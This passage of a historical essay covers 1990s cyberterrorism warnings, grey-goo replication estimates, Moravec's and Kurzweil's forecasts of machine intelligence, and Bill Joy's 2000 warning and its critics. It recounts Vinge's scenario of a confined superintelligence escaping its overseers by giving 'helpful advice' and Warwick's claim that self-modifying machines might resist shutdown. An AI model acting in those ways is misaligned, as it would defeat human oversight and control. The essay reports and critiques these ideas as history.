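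At a Senate hearing that June (*Cyber Attack*, 1998), the NSA's director cited Eligible Receiver to argue that fewer than thirty people could do considerable damage. In a letter to the journal's *Forum* (1999), a reader accepted that hoaxes spread better than real viruses and that many hackers meant no harm, but thought Smith was playing down a serious threat.

A few real incidents supported the argument from dependence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace* describes how, in 1992, a Californian refinery accidentally released toxic substances and could not warn its neighbours, because a disgruntled employee had disabled the alarm system for more than 25 sites. In 1997 a young Swede jammed Miami's 911 lines with malicious calls and paid a fine equivalent to $345. People could have died in either case. The employee was an insider, as Smith would have predicted, but the Swede was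 an outsider calling from another continent.

Dependence explains why an attack might do harm, but terrorists must also prefer such an attack to a bomb. On this point Hamre eventually came to hold something close to Smith's view. In 2003 he told FRONTLINE that terrorists want shock, and that a cash machine that will not pay out twenty dollars is only frustrating. An attacker can also study a building for months, whereas people change their software all the time. He now ranked cyberterrorism towards the bottom of the threats facing the government, below physical, biological and chemical attacks, and expected terrorists to use it mainly to add to a physical attack. He admitted that the intrusions of the late 1990s had "looked more serious than they turned out to have been", but he regretted nothing he had said, because it had made the Pentagon improve its defences. He may be right about the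 effect, but the same argument would defend a false warning equally well.

### A quarter-century of Pearl Harbor

*Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traced the comparison with Pearl Harbor in American debate from 1991 until just before Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. The study combined content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories, with a close reading of how speakers used the comparison to persuade. The meaning hardly changed in 25 years, and nearly always involved catastrophic physical damage from an attack on power, transport or similar systems. Government officials did most to spread the idea, often without evidence and without making clear who would attack, and the news media repeated their claims uncritically.

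Conway blames the media more, because she thinks they helped create the threat. The episodes of the 1990s fit Lawson and Middleton's account better. The claims about 250,000 attacks and the power grid, and the list of "tools of terror", all came from officials first. Journalists then removed the qualifications, as the Associated Press did when it reported 160,000 break-ins.

In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), the two also argue that the comparison did harm, because it led the United States to guard its infrastructure while Russia stole e-mails and influenced voters. They quote the analyst James Lewis, whose phrase "cyber Maginot Line" refers to the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. The claim of harm is plausible but much harder to establish than their findings about language. Power stations needed protection in any case, and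 texts that mention Pearl Harbor can show what speakers meant by it, but not what the government would have defended if nobody had used the phrase.

### Commissions and money

In July 1996 President Clinton set up the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection, under a retired Air Force general, Robert Marsh. It grew out of a review that followed the 1995 Oklahoma City truck bombing, which killed 168 people. The commission was to consider both physical and electronic attacks on services such as power, telephones, banking and water, but its October 1997 report dealt mostly with computers. The report found no immediate threat of a national crisis, but recommended doubling federal spending on infrastructure protection research from about $250 million a year to $500 million, then raising it to $1 billion by 2004. Martelle writes that officials had briefed the commission on Eligible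 Receiver, so this partly simulated attack helped to shape national policy.

Clinton acted on the report in May 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63). It gave the government five years to develop the ability to protect vital systems from deliberate attack, assigned a federal agency to work with each industry, and appointed a national coordinator, Richard Clarke. Private companies owned most of the systems, so the directive mainly encouraged them to set up centres where they could share reports of attacks. These centres resembled CERT more than any arms-control body. Hamre later thought talk of warfare had made this cooperation harder, because business executives assumed war was the government's job. He wished he had warned them about losing two days' sales instead.

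The military changed more quickly. Commanders had to name a security officer for every network, and in December 1998 the Pentagon created a joint task force to defend its computers. The task force later grew into United States Cyber Command. The Air Force scientists who investigated Pryce and Bevan's break-in at Rome Laboratory wrote software to detect intruders, then left to found a company that sold it back to the Pentagon as NetRanger.

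Meinel (2006), in *Hoaxers, Hackers, and Policymakers*, argues that false warnings of a deadly electronic Pearl Harbor led the FBI to divert money and attention from terrorism to hackers, and that this may have contributed to the attacks of 11 September 2001. It is reasonable to ask what else the bureau's agents could have been doing. But moving resources away from terrorism would not by itself show that the reassigned agents would have found the hijackers, so the link she suggests to the attacks is speculation.

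The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts advising the Pentagon, had also warned of an electronic Pearl Harbor. The actual incidents it listed were less alarming. They included intrusions by West German hackers in the 1980s, Dutch teenagers' entry into Pentagon computers around the time of the Gulf War, and the break-in at Rome Laboratory. According to Smith, the board's report of January 1997 called for immediate spending of $580 million on private-sector research and development of security hardware and software. He pointed out that one of its main authors, Duane Andrews, was an executive vice president of SAIC, a company that sold computer security and advice on information warfare.

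Smith did not show that Andrews had distorted the report for money, and a board of computer security experts will naturally include people from the industry. But the conflict of interest mattered because outsiders could not check the evidence. Anyone could test a claim about a flaw in Unix, but the Pentagon kept the details of Eligible Receiver secret. It asked the public to trust the people who had seen them, some of whom would profit if it did. Smith wanted an independent body with no ties to security companies to assess the threat and publish its results.

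In August 2000 the Pentagon's research programme on command and control reprinted the article containing Smith's objections in *Volume II. Information Age Anthology* (2000), which also carries excerpts from the Marsh commission's report and a chapter by Schwartau. The editors put it in a part called "Much Ado About…?", together with a study by Willis Ware, who had warned the Pentagon about shared computers in 1967.

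## 1986 to 1999: robots and microscopic machines that replace humanity

While officials worried about hackers, a handful of roboticists and computer scientists predicted that machines would replace humanity, and several of them looked forward to it. In most of their forecasts, machines would take over without any hostile intent, because they thought faster, worked for less or copied themselves faster than anything alive. In 1986, the American engineer Eric Drexler described the most extreme version of the fear of self-copying machines in his book *Engines of Creation*.

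### Grey goo

Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines smaller than a living cell that would build things by putting atoms in place. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces his design. A robot arm about a hundred atoms long adds atoms, singly or in groups, to an unfinished part. A long molecule with bumps along it holds the instructions, like a punched paper tape, and a reading device turns the bumps into movements of the arm. The machine can reproduce if the tape describes all its parts and the machine can also copy the tape. The design applies von Neumann's scheme of a constructor and a description to a machine the size of a bacterium.

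Drexler estimated that a complete replicator would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and assumed a billion to be safe. If it places a million atoms a second, it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so a single machine working alone would build 36 copies in that time. But if every copy also builds copies, the population doubles 36 times:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

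That is about 69 billion replicators. At a billion atoms each, they would weigh only a milligram or two in total and be almost invisible. About eight hours later they would weigh a ton. Drexler continued the calculation until the replicators outweighed the Earth, in under two days, but added that they would run out of chemicals long before then.

K. Eric Drexler's main worry in *Engines of Creation* (1986) was a replicator that could feed on living things. Tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days, a scenario that became known as grey goo. According to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, the book gave the idea only two paragraphs and a footnote, but popular outlets, including *Omni* magazine, spread it the same year.

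*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic analysis of the limits. Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, calculated that a replicator that copied itself every 100 seconds could convert all life on Earth into more replicators in about two hours if its doubling rate were the only limit. He then accounted for other limits that this calculation leaves out.

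Unlike a computer worm, grey goo would have to find its own materials and energy. Rock contains too little energy, so the goo would have to eat living things for both fuel and carbon. Since life is about 23 per cent carbon by weight, less than a quarter of it could become carbon-based replicators. The designs of the time also needed far more sulphur than living things contain, which could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. Distance offers protection against an accident but hardly any against an attack. Replicators drifting on the wind from one place would take about a month to cover the planet, but an attacker who spread a million of them evenly around the world could reduce that to 40 minutes.

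Heat sets the tightest limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators gives off about 100 million joules of waste heat. The world has about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, so he put the heat from the final doubling at roughly 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. In his model, a planet 4°C warmer than normal radiates about 10¹⁶ extra watts, so the final doubling would take:

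5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds

This is how Freitas arrived at about 20 months. Faster goo would heat the planet more, and satellites would detect it sooner.

Twenty months is little comfort if nobody can stop the goo, and Freitas was relying on defensive machines about as advanced as the attackers. The figure also depends heavily on the assumed waste heat. Drexler thought the most efficient chemistry possible might waste only a thousandth as much, in which case the final doubling could take less than twenty minutes without boiling the oceans. Freitas knew of no design that came close. He was more persuasive about accidents. A machine that can digest every kind of living matter would be extremely hard to design, so it is unlikely to emerge from a laboratory mistake. The fastest natural replicators, bacteria that divide every 15 to 20 minutes, can each eat only certain foods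 under certain conditions. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported that Drexler had come to accept that manufacturing with atoms does not need self-replicating machines.

### How Moravec measured a brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) that robots would replace humanity. He believed that machine intelligence mainly required faster computers, which was an unusual view in the early 1970s. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed new ideas, or, as he joked, two Newtons and three Einsteins. But Moravec had found a mainframe too slow for even simple vision.

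His best-known estimate, which Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out in full, starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

1. The retina looks for edges and movement at about a million points, about ten times a second. That makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
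3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The comparison adds little support to his estimate, since nobody had measured what share of his brain Kasparov used, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

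The estimate and the date both changed over the years, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, openly recounts:

| When he made the estimate | Brain's power, in operations per second | Method | When a computer would match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | Compared switching in brains and in circuits | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo moon programme |
| *Mind Children* | 10 trillion | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
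| *Robot* | 100 trillion | Retina, scaled up by volume | About 2030, for $1,000 |

The date did not always recede, though the last column alone might suggest that it did. The 1974 forecast depended on a few billion dollars that nobody spent. Between the two books the date hardly moved, even though the target rose tenfold and the budget fell tenfold, because the cost of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

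Critics disputed nearly every step of Moravec's argument. A contributor to the website Serendip Studio objected that the retina does much more than the one task Moravec counted, and that the brain is a parallel network rather than a machine that carries out one instruction at a time. The same critic guessed that a trillion neurons might each perform a million operations a second, and calculated that this was ten billion times Moravec's figure. The critic had confused operations with millions of operations, and the correct multiple is ten thousand.

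In 1985 John Stevens had made a more serious objection in *Byte* magazine. He wrote that a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to simulate a hundredth of a second in the life of one retinal cell. A forum thread, also titled *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reproduces the passage. Moravec could answer that his figure was for efficient programs that do the same job as a group of a thousand neurons, without simulating what goes on inside each one. The disagreement is over whether the brain's useful work can be separated from its chemistry. It evidently can for edge detection, but nobody in the 1990s knew whether this was true of the rest of the brain.

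The last step, from retina to brain, is also shaky. By the figures in Moravec's 1998 paper, the brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume would make the estimate a hundred times smaller.

Errors of this size matter little for the date. Moravec thought that computers were doubling in performance every 12 to 18 months. A hundredfold error is less than seven doublings, so it moves the date by seven to ten years, and a ten-thousandfold error by 13 to 20. The forecast depended much more on whether the doubling would continue, and Moravec was right to dismiss the engineers who said it was ending. By the mid-2020s a graphics processor that cost under $2,000 could perform more than 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second. Gwern (2026) writes of Moravec's "vindication" in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*.

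Matching the brain's computing power did not by itself produce a mind. Moravec's evidence that ability follows computing power came from robot vision, where 1 MIPS could track a white line and 100 MIPS could follow a road. By his own account, the data faded out at about 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of his figure for the brain. He allowed extra time for robots and wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that they would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later argued that having plenty of computing power does not mean anyone is close to creating programs that can do AI research and improve themselves. The principle is sound, but his example, that no program could understand a page of code as well as a beginner, is now out of date.

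### Do superior competitors always win?

Moravec also argued in *Robot* that such machines, once they existed, would displace people, because species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. His example was South America, where most of the pouched mammals died out after a land bridge let in mammals from the north. He wrote that robot industries would similarly compete with one another for materials, energy and space, until people could no longer afford to live.

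The biological record is less clear-cut than Moravec's rule suggests. Armadillos, porcupines and opossums crossed the land bridge from south to north and still live in North America, and the opossum is a pouched mammal. Some of the large pouched predators seem to have died out before their northern rivals arrived. The rule may also be circular, because if "superior" means only "the one that survived", it can never be wrong. Ecologists use a more careful version, in which two species cannot live together indefinitely if the same scarce resource limits both. That version gives Moravec some support, because robots would not need food but would need land and energy, as humans do.

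Moravec's argument is stronger as economics. He pointed out that people do not live in a completely free market, and that governments could tax the robot industries and support everyone in comfort, perhaps for a long time. The opossums had no such protection, but it would last only as long as the machines and their owners obeyed the law. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) quotes Moravec's reason for confidence, that "antisocial software would sell poorly". This may hold while people are the customers, and for faults they can see, but it cannot hold after people have been priced out of the market, as Moravec predicted they would be.

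Nobody in this forecast sets out to kill anyone. Gradual displacement might eliminate humanity just as extermination would, but people would have years to change course, which they would not have in a robot attack like the one in *R.U.R.*

*Wired* profiled Moravec in 1995 under a headline saying that robots would displace humanity after 2040 but that he "isn't worried" (collected by Elon University). He regarded the robots as children, and thought that in the long run they were more likely than our biological descendants to "resurrect us".

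### Those who hoped to join the machines and those who were afraid

Like Moravec, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, was cheerful. He asked in *Scientific American* whether robots would inherit the earth, and answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." Taylor and Dorin quote an earlier version of this consolation from a 1932 story by John W. Campbell, in which the last humans tell themselves that "the children of men still live" in their machines.

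*Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) starts from the limits of the body. Experiments suggested that people cannot learn and retain more than about two bits of information a second. At that rate, twelve hours of study a day for a hundred years would yield about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky gave no date but expected people to replace worn-out organs, then parts of the brain, and finally the whole brain. A replacement brain might think a million times faster, so that half a minute felt like a year. He disliked the question of whether machines would replace "us", because we would have turned ourselves into the machines.

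When Minsky tried out these ideas on several groups, at least three-quarters of the audience seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. He found this worrying and wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous. He did not discuss what would happen to them if they declined the new brains. He was more careful about Drexler's assemblers. He advised caution with anything that can reproduce, "such as ourselves", and calculated that if an assembler took a week to copy itself, there would be a billion in less than a year.

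Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, was equally hopeful in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He expected people to merge with their machines and live on as software. He estimated that the brain performs 20,000 trillion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Yet he expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed sooner than Moravec did, around 2020, because he believed the growth of computing would keep speeding up. In 2024 he was still predicting a merger by 2045, according to Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI*.

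Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was much less sure that people would be included. In March 1993 he told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Enthusiasts had been predicting "thirty years" for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) adopted Good's argument that an intelligent machine would design a better one, but rejected the hope that it would remain a tool, writing that people are not the tools of rabbits. He called the point of runaway improvement the "Singularity" because nobody before it could predict what came after.

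Vinge listed the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result, and thought it might not be the worst. Drexler had suggested confining such a machine and examining its work before using it. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Five years of planning by the prisoner would last less than three minutes for the masters, and the prisoner would eventually escape by giving them "helpful advice". People could refuse all of the machine's advice, but then they would have no reason to keep it. He also thought that building rules into its mind would fail, because strict rules would make it less capable and competitors would build one without them. He thought a ban would fail for the same reason. This was perhaps his weakest claim, because he offered no evidence about bans that governments had tried, and the nuclear treaties,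 despite their gaps, suggest that rivals do sometimes agree to limits.

Vinge was nevertheless fairer to his opponents than most forecasters. He reported that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. He added that a minority thought single neurons might do far more than people generally believed, and that computers might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, the Singularity might never come, and progress in hardware would level off in the early 2000s.

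Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, was the most openly frightened. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he argued that businesses would automate to save money and armies would give their robots more and more freedom to keep up with rivals. Machines that altered themselves might come to resist being switched off, because those that did would last longer. People would become "merely an insignificant historical dot". The publisher promised in the book's blurb that robots would have the brainpower of cats within five years, but Moravec estimated that the self-driving vehicles his own company was building in 2004 had about the brainpower of a guppy.

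Reviewers were unkind. John Durant, in the *New Statesman*, objected to a passage that described Deep Blue as deliberately letting Kasparov win their 1996 match, and asked why Warwick continued his research if he believed all this. Two Russian physiologists replied that people could use other machines against any that rebelled. Warwick's argument about survival does not require machines to have human feelings, and in that respect it was better than his Deep Blue example. Warwick himself proposed that people become cyborgs by adding computers to their brains.

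Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build artificial brains in Japan in the 1990s, hoped for godlike machines but expected a catastrophe. He thought that people who wanted to build them would eventually fight those who wanted to stop them, and that this war would kill billions before any machine could. He called the result "gigadeath", after "megadeath", the nuclear strategists' word for a million deaths. The term is one of the clearest examples of the vocabulary of nuclear war being applied to computers.

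### Prophecy and forecast

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, noticed how much these books resemble Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. According to Geraci (2008), *Apocalyptic AI*, the ancient writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil similarly found the body slow, forgetful and mortal, expected a world of pure intelligence, and hoped to enter it as software. Both also promised a kind of resurrection, in which future machines would simulate the dead. Most of the modern writers rejected the God of the Bible, but Kurzweil called the work a "spiritual quest".

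Geraci used Japan to show that Western engineers could have told a different story about robots. When Japanese factories introduced their first robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed a ceremony and workers brought flowers. The robots became part of the existing world, which nobody needed to escape. The contrast is suggestive, but Geraci was comparing American bestsellers with Japanese customs rather than with Japanese forecasts.

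A forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be true, so the resemblance alone is not a good reason to dismiss Moravec and Kurzweil. Moravec gave a number, a method and a date, and unlike most prophets he changed them when he had better data. Geraci did not claim to have refuted him. He wrote that the promises deserved study whether or not they were plausible, because they shaped public discussion. Brooks went further and spoke of "techno religion", but his case against a fixed date is that exponential curves are misused, and it does not depend on the comparison with religion.

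The resemblance does give readers a reason to check which parts of a book are based on measurements and which on hope. The growth of computing power had been measured, but no trend pointed to the resurrection of the dead. Geraci's pattern fits the frightened authors poorly, since Warwick offered no paradise and Vinge would not say what came next.

### Publicity and money

The predictions attracted attention. *Scientific American* published both Minsky and Moravec, and *Wired* collected outraged reactions to Moravec, which Elon University preserves. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, said *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose used the word "horrific" twice in a long essay. By 2009 *Rolling Stone* had profiled Kurzweil, and the Tribeca Film Festival had selected a documentary about him, one of 24 films chosen from more than 2,200 entries.

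An effect on research money is much harder to find. The publisher's summary of Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI* says the idea influenced government research funding, but gives no example. Geraci points to official American reports that repeated the ideas, but the reports don't show that anyone received a grant because of those ideas. He also points to Singularity University in California, which Kurzweil helped to found. The university shows that the beliefs could raise money, but it was a place to teach and spread them rather than a robotics laboratory.

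Moravec's own history suggests that the effect was small, at least at first. He had asked for an effort on the scale of Apollo or the weapons laboratories, and by his account no such project came. Until about 1990, the computers available to robotics researchers were roughly as fast as when he started. The successes he listed in 1998 included guided bombs, cruise missiles and machines that read handwritten addresses for the Post Office, all of which had buyers regardless of any theory about the future of mankind. He later left Carnegie Mellon for Seegrid, which designed warehouse robots. Geraci recalls in *Engineering Prophecies* that when he wrote to Moravec, Moravec answered that he was too busy building the future to discuss it.

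## 2000 to 2006: Bill Joy's warning and its effect on nanotechnology

Bill Joy read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s and felt calm about the future afterwards. When he reread it in 1999, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. In April 2000 he published an essay in *Wired* that helped bring the fear of grey goo to Congress.

Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix, and the machines infected by Morris's worm in 1988 ran that version or its descendants. He was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had co-chaired the committee that advised the president on information technology. That July, Karin (2000), the director of a national supercomputing partnership, wrote that the essay was causing a stir and that Joy had repeated his warning at several forums and on CNN.

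### Joy's argument

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traces his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, and he changed his mind largely because of hardware. He had expected chips to stop improving in about 2010, but in 1999 a physicist friend told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for the robots that Moravec and Kurzweil had forecast. He also thought that somebody would probably make the breakthrough needed for Drexler's assemblers within twenty years.

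The essay takes in Joy's childhood, Michelangelo and the Dalai Lama, but its central argument is fairly simple:

1. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and secret knowledge, and biological and chemical weapons tended to need large programmes, so few except states could make them.
2. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics will need neither rare materials nor large plants. Knowledge will be enough, and anyone can copy knowledge.
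3. The products of all three can copy themselves, so a small release could grow into a catastrophe.
4. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to do harm that once took a state.
5. Defences will arrive too late or be as dangerous as the threat.
6. People should therefore give up developing the most dangerous of these technologies, even if that means limiting the pursuit of some knowledge.

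Joy called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", a phrase modelled on "weapons of mass destruction". Two years earlier Hamre had listed cyberattacks among the "tools of terror", beside nerve gas and nuclear weapons, but Joy, who had worked on computer networks for 25 years, treated runaway programs as the milder danger. He wrote that programs could copy themselves out of control on a network, but at worst they would disable a machine or bring down the network. Machines or organisms that did the same in the physical world could do far more damage.

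Joy thought weapons were becoming more like programs, which take great effort to create but almost none to copy. Building a nuclear weapon requires someone to mine and refine uranium, but an idea spreads freely once it is public.

Of Joy's three technologies, the argument fits genetic engineering best, because bacteria and viruses already copy themselves. But the germs in older biological weapons also copied themselves, and knowledge had not been enough to use them. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet it failed to kill anyone with anthrax or botulinum toxin. The argument would fit nanotechnology only after somebody had built the first replicator. It fits robotics worst, because a robot would need motors, metals and chips to build another, and chips come from some of the largest and most expensive factories in the world.

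Joy's fifth step also needs more support than he gave it. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would protect the living world as an immune system protects a body. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the living world, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. That is a good objection to Drexler's shield, but it does not apply to defenses such as a vaccine or a better filter.

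Joy's example of giving up a technology was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, later written into a treaty, the 1972 convention. In his account, the United States saw that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that terrorists could then easily duplicate them. He did not mention that the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors. Joy wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale, covering private companies and computer networks, and admitted that people would lose some privacy and companies some secrets. He also wanted scientists to swear an oath like that of doctors, and hoped to involve the organisers of the Pugwash meetings, which he thought had begun about fifteen years too late.

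### The Unabomber's passage

The part of Kurzweil's book that troubled Joy most was a long quotation about a future in which machines can do everything better than people. People would let the machines make more and more decisions, because the results would be better, until society became too complex for people to run. Turning the machines off would then amount to suicide. Alternatively, a small elite might keep control of the machines and, having no use for everybody else, kill them, let them die out, or keep them like domestic animals.

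The reader learns only on the next page that the author is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a former mathematician. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted bombs that killed three people and injured 23. One bomb killed the owner of a computer shop in California, and another badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. Kaczynski had offered to stop if newspapers printed his manifesto. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published it jointly, and his brother recognised the ideas and led the police to him. Gelernter wrote afterwards that he would have advised against publishing it.

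The quotation understandably gave offence. Kaczynski had killed people to get his writing read, and two famous technologists were now recommending him to a large audience. Joy called him murderous and criminally insane, and felt that he might have been the next target. But Joy also saw "some merit in the reasoning", and he used to show friends the passage and watch their reactions when they learned who had written it.

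Joy was right that a murderer's argument can be sound. Kaczynski's is a fair account of how people might lose control without any machine rebelling. Brunner's tapeworm had likewise been safe because people depended too much on the network to switch it off. But Joy could have made the point without Kaczynski. Samuel Butler had written in 1863 that people were becoming servants of their machines, and Joy's essay quotes George Dyson's book *Darwin Among the Machines*, which takes its title from Butler's letter.

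Kaczynski's life was more relevant to knowledge-enabled mass destruction than his manifesto was. He worked alone for 17 years and killed three people with home-made bombs. Joy remarked that we were lucky Kaczynski was not a molecular biologist. Joy was thinking of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a biologist driven mad by the murder of his family releases a new disease.

### Can society hold technology back?

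John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid thought Joy had tunnel vision because he projected the technology forwards and ignored everything around it. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) starts with nuclear power. In 1940 a physicist predicted that uranium would soon heat people's houses and power their cars. As late as 1974 experts expected the United States to have 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it ended up with about a hundred. The forecasters had left out cost, protest and regulation.

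Their best example is genetically modified food, which looked unstoppable in the late 1990s. Within a few years, European regulators, Indian protesters and worried shoppers had turned it into a commercial problem. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and then had to spend hundreds of millions dealing with crops that the maize had contaminated.

Brown and Duguid also compare the fear of self-copying machines with the economist Thomas Malthus's fear that population would outgrow the food supply. Malthus assumed that population doubles every 25 years, while food production grows by the same fixed amount in each such period. Over two centuries, population would double eight times, reaching 2⁸ = 256 times its original size, while food production would reach only nine times its original level. Population in fact grew about sixfold, and food production kept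 up. IBM's researchers had similarly found that the early doubling of computer viruses did not last.

These examples show that society can slow down products that companies sell openly. Joy was more worried about someone working in secret, who needs no customers or licence. Brown and Duguid answer that laboratories watch one another closely, which makes a release easier to prevent and trace. In a note they concede that people who cut themselves off, as Kaczynski did, can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". Joy disputed that qualification, so they needed to argue for it.

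Brown and Duguid are more persuasive about replication itself. Every replicator needs surroundings that suit it. A tropical seaweed was spreading along the French coast because it had no predators there, and artificial replicators would need far more specific conditions than seaweed does. Ralph Merkle, who designed molecular machines on computers with Drexler, said that such machines work only in carefully controlled environments. Brown and Duguid add that a virus which kills too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. This last point is less reassuring, because a disease could kill a tenth of humanity before it died out.

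Brown and Duguid thought robots were no threat because robots have no social life and so cannot learn language or common sense as children do. At a conference at MIT in 2000, experts had collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale from zero to five. Brown and Duguid wrote that computers were almost as far as ever from the language skills of a five-year-old, which has not been true for some years.

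They ended by hoping that Joy's warning would help prevent what he feared. That may happen, but nobody could then tell from the outcome whether the warning had been useful or mistaken. Hamre's defence of his own warnings had the same problem.

### The cost of giving up research

Kurzweil's book had started Joy worrying, and in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) says that he often defended Joy in public against people who thought such technologies impossible. But he opposed Joy's remedy of giving up whole fields. He argued that this would mean telling people with cancer that research on their treatment had stopped because somebody might misuse it. He also thought it would fail, because nanotechnology was the result of thousands of efforts to make things smaller rather than a single project. Work would continue underground, and only the least responsible people would have the knowledge.

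Kurzweil supported this by again quoting Kaczynski, whom he called "one observer." The quoted passage argues that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and drop the bad, because modern medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computing and a rich industrial society. Kurzweil concluded that people should keep nearly all technology, although Kaczynski had wanted them to drop all of it.

The Soviet biological weapons programme supports Kurzweil's claim that banned work can continue in secret. But a superpower ran that programme, not terrorists, and it was very expensive. A ban may therefore work reasonably well against small groups as long as the forbidden work remains expensive. Joy expected it to become cheap, so the ban's success depends a good deal on when it begins.

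Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defence could work. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks. He said that anti-virus software and its users had instead kept the damage to much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers. He answered the objection that computer viruses don't kill by saying that this helped his case, because people release programs that don't kill more readily and defend against them less seriously.

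He had a point about motives, but his comparison uses an average. Low total damage from thousands of small outbreaks does not show how bad the worst possible one would be. Owners of infected computers could also restart them, restore their files and install a remedy developed from the first infections. A lethal disease can kill its first victims before anyone finds a remedy.

Joy and Kurzweil agreed more than their audiences may have thought. Kurzweil accepted that engineers should give up certain designs, and by Kurzweil's account Joy accepted that technology should advance. They disagreed about how much technology to give up.

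### Would the software work?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had helped invent virtual reality, thought the machines would never get that far. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) accepts that hardware was improving astonishingly fast but denies that software was. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index his files. His new one was far faster in every respect but needed all night, because the work many programs must do grows faster than the amount of data, and because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks.

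His main complaint was that software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", so a small error can stop a whole program, and large programs contain many old parts that do not quite fit together. He also did not expect programs to evolve their way out of the problem, because he thought that things able to change quickly can change only a little. Germs soon adapt to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to become owls. He imagined Windows crashing just as the robots were about to consume humanity, and predicted a "planet of helpdesks" on which nearly everyone has a job maintaining computers. In an interview with MetroActive the next year, he said flatly that Joy's destructive nanobots were not possible.

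Joy had also spent his career struggling with unreliable software, but he drew the opposite lesson. He thought people who could not make an operating system work properly were unlikely to get a new species right first time. The early history of worms supports him. The Xerox worm and Morris's worm both did most of their damage by mistake, and their flaws did not stop them from spreading.

Lanier's objection is stronger against robots that run a world of their own, since they would need a great deal of working software. But he also wrote that there was no evidence that people could create programs able to design better computers, which is out of date now that programs write and correct other programs. He offered little argument against the danger of an engineered disease, which infected cells would copy. He expected incompatible databases to slow biologists down, which might delay such a disease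 but would not prevent it.

### Rules for machines that nobody had built

Joy's more technical critics complained that he had ignored people who had studied the subject for years. The philosopher Max More made this point in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), and also argued that giving up the research was unrealistic. Joy had anticipated the first objection in his essay and answered that knowing about a danger is no excuse for doing nothing.

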